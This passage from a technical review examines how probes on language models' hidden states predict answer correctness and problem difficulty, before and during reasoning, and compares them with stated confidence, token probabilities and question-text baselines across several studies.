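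A model that reasons before answering may have no judgement at the end of the question and form one many tokens later, so researchers would have to read the logits and the hidden state at the same points before and after the reasoning. The hidden state after the reasoning may also reflect a confident wrong conclusion. In tests on factual questions, the probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* did not detect wrong answers that a model gave consistently. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that its probe detected failures due to "capability gaps" less often than near misses. On the hardest questions, then, the logits and the probe may agree and both be wrong.

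## Predicting success on hard problems before and during an answer

A researcher can estimate how likely a model is to succeed before it answers, when there is no statement yet for a readout to judge. The estimate can help decide, for example, whether a question needs a larger model or a longer answer. To get it, the researcher runs the model on many questions, saves the hidden state at the last token of each, and then lets the model answer. Once the answers are marked, the researcher trains a linear probe to predict from the saved state whether the answer was correct. The probe has the same target as P(IK), the forecast that Kadavath and colleagues trained.

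### Reading the end of the question

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used labelled centroids, scoring each question by its position along the line from the average state before incorrect answers to the average state before correct ones. They computed this direction from trivia questions for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on five other datasets without retraining. They compared it with two alternatives. One was the model's stated confidence, a number from 0 to 100% that it gave when prompted. The other was a classifier that saw only the question's text, through an embedding from a separate OpenAI model. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the six models:

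| Questions | Trivia direction | Stated confidence | Question text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

On trivia, the question's text predicted success slightly better than the hidden states did, so success there depends largely on the kind of question. The hidden states were better predictors on most of the other datasets, which suggests that the direction also carries information about the particular model.

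The comparison with stated confidence is less informative, because some models' stated confidence scored almost exactly 0.50, as it would if they gave nearly the same number every time. When the number did vary, it sometimes predicted success well. On arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence scored 0.91, compared with 0.84 for its hidden states. The study did not test a predictor based on logits, such as the probability a model assigns to "yes" when asked whether it will answer correctly.

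The direction seems to track how familiar the subject of a question is. Questions that some models answered with "I don't know" had the lowest scores. For Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct birth years included Einstein's and Darwin's. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers put A. A. Milne's birth in 1892 instead of 1882. The model had presumably read a lot about Milne, and nothing at the end of the question indicated that it would get a digit wrong.

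The trivia direction failed on GSM8K partly because it was trained on a different kind of question. A classifier that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on GSM8K itself was right 65–67% of the time, compared with about 50% for the trivia direction (both figures apparently weight right and wrong answers equally). The hidden states therefore held a weak signal about success in maths. The models solved only 11–44% of these problems, which suggests that they did little working before answering.

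### Hard for people and hard for the model

A question can be hard for people without being hard for a particular model. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict difficulty ratings. For competition problems rated from students' results, the best probe's ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the ratings. For GSM8K problems rated from other language models' results, the best correlation was 0.58. The gap could come from differences between the two sets of problems as well as from the ratings.

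Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, removed this ambiguity by predicting both kinds of difficulty for the same competition problems. They measured a model's own difficulty by its success rate over repeated attempts. They also ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort, and compared each probe with a linear model that used only the words in the question. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect ordering:

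| Target and readout | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for people, hidden states | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Difficulty for people, question's words | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's own success rate, hidden states | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's own success rate, question's words | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

At every level of reasoning effort, probes predicted how hard a problem is for humans more accurately than whether the model would solve it, and their predictions of the model's success got worse as it reasoned longer. At higher effort, the number of tokens the model wrote also tracked human difficulty more closely, even on problems it could reliably solve. Even so, the probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than human difficulty did at every level of effort.

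The word-based forecast also gets worse, although the words are the same at all three levels. At least part of the decline must therefore come from what is being predicted, because the model's failures depend less on anything visible in the question. Noisy labels may also contribute, since the researchers made only five attempts per problem with GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 50 for the smaller Qwen models. If the true success rates on two problems are 90% and 97%, the model will get five out of five on both about half the time, and they will be labeled equally easy. With 50 attempts, it would get a perfect score on both about once in a thousand times.

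In another test, the probes predicted whether the most common of five answers would be correct. Their AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.70 and then 0.64 as effort increased, while the success rate rose from 87% to 92%. A small neural network scored 0.79, 0.67 and 0.76 at the same three levels, so Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal is still present at high effort in a non-linear form. This is possible, but the network's correlation with the success rate in the earlier test was only 0.11 at high effort. The AUROCs are also averages over three datasets, and in one of them the model failed only two of 30 problems at high effort. With two failures, chance typically moves an AUROC near 0.5 by about 0.21, which alone moves the average by 0.07 if the three datasets count equally.

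Forecasts can look much stronger when the answers are short and the tasks vary widely in difficulty. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used hidden states to predict whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks would pass its tests. The AUROC was 0.88, and 0.84 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from the hidden states. But prompt length is only one sign of difficulty. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and the model could write at most 1,024 tokens, so a probe could do well by recognising tasks that need a long program. On the same benchmark, Lugoloobi and colleagues got 0.90 from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 0.84 from the words of the task. For a 7B reasoning model, the words did slightly better than the hidden states.

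### Outcomes that aren't settled yet

Even a perfect forecast can have a low AUROC. Let s be the probability that a model solves a given problem, and let Y be 1 if a particular attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Then

Var(Y) = Var(s) + E[s(1 − s)]

The first term is the variation between problems, and the second is the variation between attempts at the same problem. If the model samples its tokens at random, nobody can predict the second kind from the question. Suppose s is 0.9 for half the problems and 0.1 for the rest. A readout that gives s exactly has an AUROC of 0.90. If the two values are 0.6 and 0.4, the AUROC of an exact readout is only 0.60. Problems at the edge of a model's ability are more like the second case, so a weak forecast on them doesn't show that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, or even that the readout is bad.

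The outcome can change at many points during long reasoning. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found evidence in GPT-3.5, now an old model, that choosing one likely token over another can lead to a different final answer. Always picking the most probable token avoids this randomness, but the model still has to carry out the reasoning, and its hidden state at the end of the question may contain little about steps thousands of tokens later. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict up to eight tokens ahead from hidden states during reasoning and found that these states generally held limited information about what followed. Longer-range predictions worked only for tasks whose solutions have a regular pattern.

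*Stop Before You Fail* (2025) found that even before a reasoning model began its answer, linear classifiers on the hidden states at the question's last token could separate problems it would solve from those it would not. These states also reflected how much reasoning a correct answer would take, so the classifiers may have detected that.

*Reasoning Theater* shows that how early a model's final answer can be predicted depends on the difficulty of the question. At successive points in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, the researchers tried to predict the final multiple-choice answer by applying a probe to the hidden states so far, by interrupting the model and reading its logits for the four options, and by asking another language model to infer the answer from the text. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the logits were well above chance from the start, while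 predictions from the text became accurate only later. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

A weak reading at the start of a GPQA-Diamond answer is what we would expect if the model hasn't yet reached an answer, and the logits and hidden states agree on this. Smaller models also took longer to settle on answers to the same MMLU questions, and the probe for the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, began near chance. But all three methods predict which answer the model will give, so they can't show whether that answer will be right.

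### Forecasts during the answer

The hidden state after a few sentences of reasoning can already help predict whether the final answer will be correct. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the hidden state from the first step predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787, 98% of the AUROC obtained from the full reasoning. For a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first-step AUROC was 0.686. The gap between the average probe scores of correct and incorrect attempts was largest at the first step in Qwen2.5-3B, at 0.41, but grew from 0.11 to 0.38 during reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B.

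An early forecast of success may still reflect only the question's difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested this on short logic puzzles, using the first 48 tokens of reasoning from attempts that had not yet stated an answer. A probe on the hidden states predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the model's own tokens. On a second set of 1,164 questions, however, token probabilities combined with simple features of the question, such as the number of steps in the proof, predicted success about as well as the hidden states.

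When a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same question were paired, the probe still scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. With only 73 pairs, chance typically moves that figure by about five points. A fine-tuned language model given the same tokens did about as well, which means much of the signal was visible in the text.

In the same study, the correct conclusion had already appeared before the line reserved for it in 56% of the attempts with a readable final answer. A probe reading taken just before that line may therefore reflect an answer already written rather than predict one.

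### Capability gaps and near misses

To find out whether a failure was bound to happen, researchers can restart the model from different points in its reasoning and see how often it recovers. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* did this for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 36,000 hard maths problems. At each tested point t, the researchers usually sampled 8 or 16 continuations and recorded V(t), the share that reached the correct answer. They then took the best value at that point or any later one:

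V*(t) = the largest V(t′) for t′ ≥ t

The failure is a capability gap if V* is at most 0.1 before any reasoning. It is a near miss if V* stays above 0.1 through the last tested point, where the model could still have recovered. The remaining attempts were lost midway, with V* starting above 0.1 and later dropping to 0.1 or below, for example because of a sign error in an otherwise promising solution.

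The main probe was a small transformer that read the hidden states of all the steps so far and predicted whether the final answer would be correct. A wrong answer counts as missed if the probe's final score for it was at least 0.5:

| Type of failure | Share of 8B failures | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Lost midway | 38% | 71.4% | 81.5% |
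| Near miss | 9% | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The probe missed capability gaps and attempts lost midway about equally often, and near misses much less often. Overall it missed 77% of wrong answers, largely because of the cutoff. The 8B model was right in 83% of its attempts, so a calibrated probe gives a chance of success below one half only when the evidence of failure is strong. If scores were normally distributed, we would expect this probe, with its AUROC of 0.81, to miss about 74% of wrong answers. A higher cutoff would catch more errors but also flag more correct answers.

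The difference between the types needs another explanation. In a near miss, the model can still reach the right answer late in its reasoning, so it may not have settled on a wrong one. In the other two types, it has usually passed the point where the right answer was likely. The probe may therefore be better at detecting an unsettled answer than a wrong one. This would fit the earlier finding in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* that a probe failed to detect wrong answers a model gave consistently.

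But this pattern depends partly on the probe. In the 8B model, the main probe scored a randomly chosen attempt lost midway higher than a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time. A second probe, trained partly on how often continuations succeeded, did so only 40% of the time with hidden states from the same layers. The two probes differed in several other ways, so their training labels may not be the only cause of the gap.

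The hidden states also added fairly little to what was visible in the text. A classifier using 11 simple features, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked, had an AUROC of 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe reached 0.81 for both, short of the minimum improvement of 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance. When they trained probes to find the step where an attempt was lost, none beat a rule that always guessed a fixed fraction of the way through. On the 4B model, the best-tested probe came within two steps 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the rule. However, the stored hidden states often came from slightly too early in the text, which may have put the probes at a disadvantage.

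A "capability gap" means that the model rarely succeeded when each continuation was limited to 4,096 tokens, whether because it lacked a fact, didn't find a method or ran out of space. The test can't establish that the model lacked knowledge. A problem that it could solve with 10,000 tokens of reasoning, which is within the limit of about 16,000 for its original attempts, could still count as a capability gap.

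The hidden states also did not clearly separate problems beyond the model's ability from attempts that went wrong midway. For the 8B model, a classifier that used hidden states had an AUROC of 0.646, below the 0.666 of the best baseline without them. Using features from transcoders, which re-express a layer's feed-forward computation as a large number of mostly inactive features, raised the AUROC to 0.721. The model therefore contains some information about the type of failure, but a weak correctness signal alone is not enough to tell which type occurred.

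### Do the probe and the output miss the same problems?

Whether hidden states predict success better than the model's output probably depends on which output measure we use. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* found that reasoning models' stated confidence on factual questions was too high, while a probe of the hidden states at the start of the answer was well calibrated. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), hidden states clearly showed that a model was working from a corrupted intermediate result, but its stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final output looked plausible. In both cases, a probe can flag errors that the model states with confidence.

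The model's token probabilities over several attempts may contain more information than its stated confidence. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) used three features of the distribution of failed attempts, without hidden states, to distinguish failures caused by unlucky sampling from those that persisted however often the model tried again. This kind of output readout might recognise a near miss as well as a probe does, but both may miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

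Total scores can't answer the question, because two readouts with the same AUROC may fail on different problems. A direct test would compare their misses one by one. Suppose a probe misses 80% of wrong answers and an output score misses 75%. If their errors were unrelated, 60% of the wrong answers would escape both. If that overlap were instead near 75%, the probe would catch almost nothing that the output score misses. Each type of failure should be compared separately. Capability gaps and attempts lost midway make up over 90% of the 8B model's errors, so a combined comparison would hide any difference on near misses.
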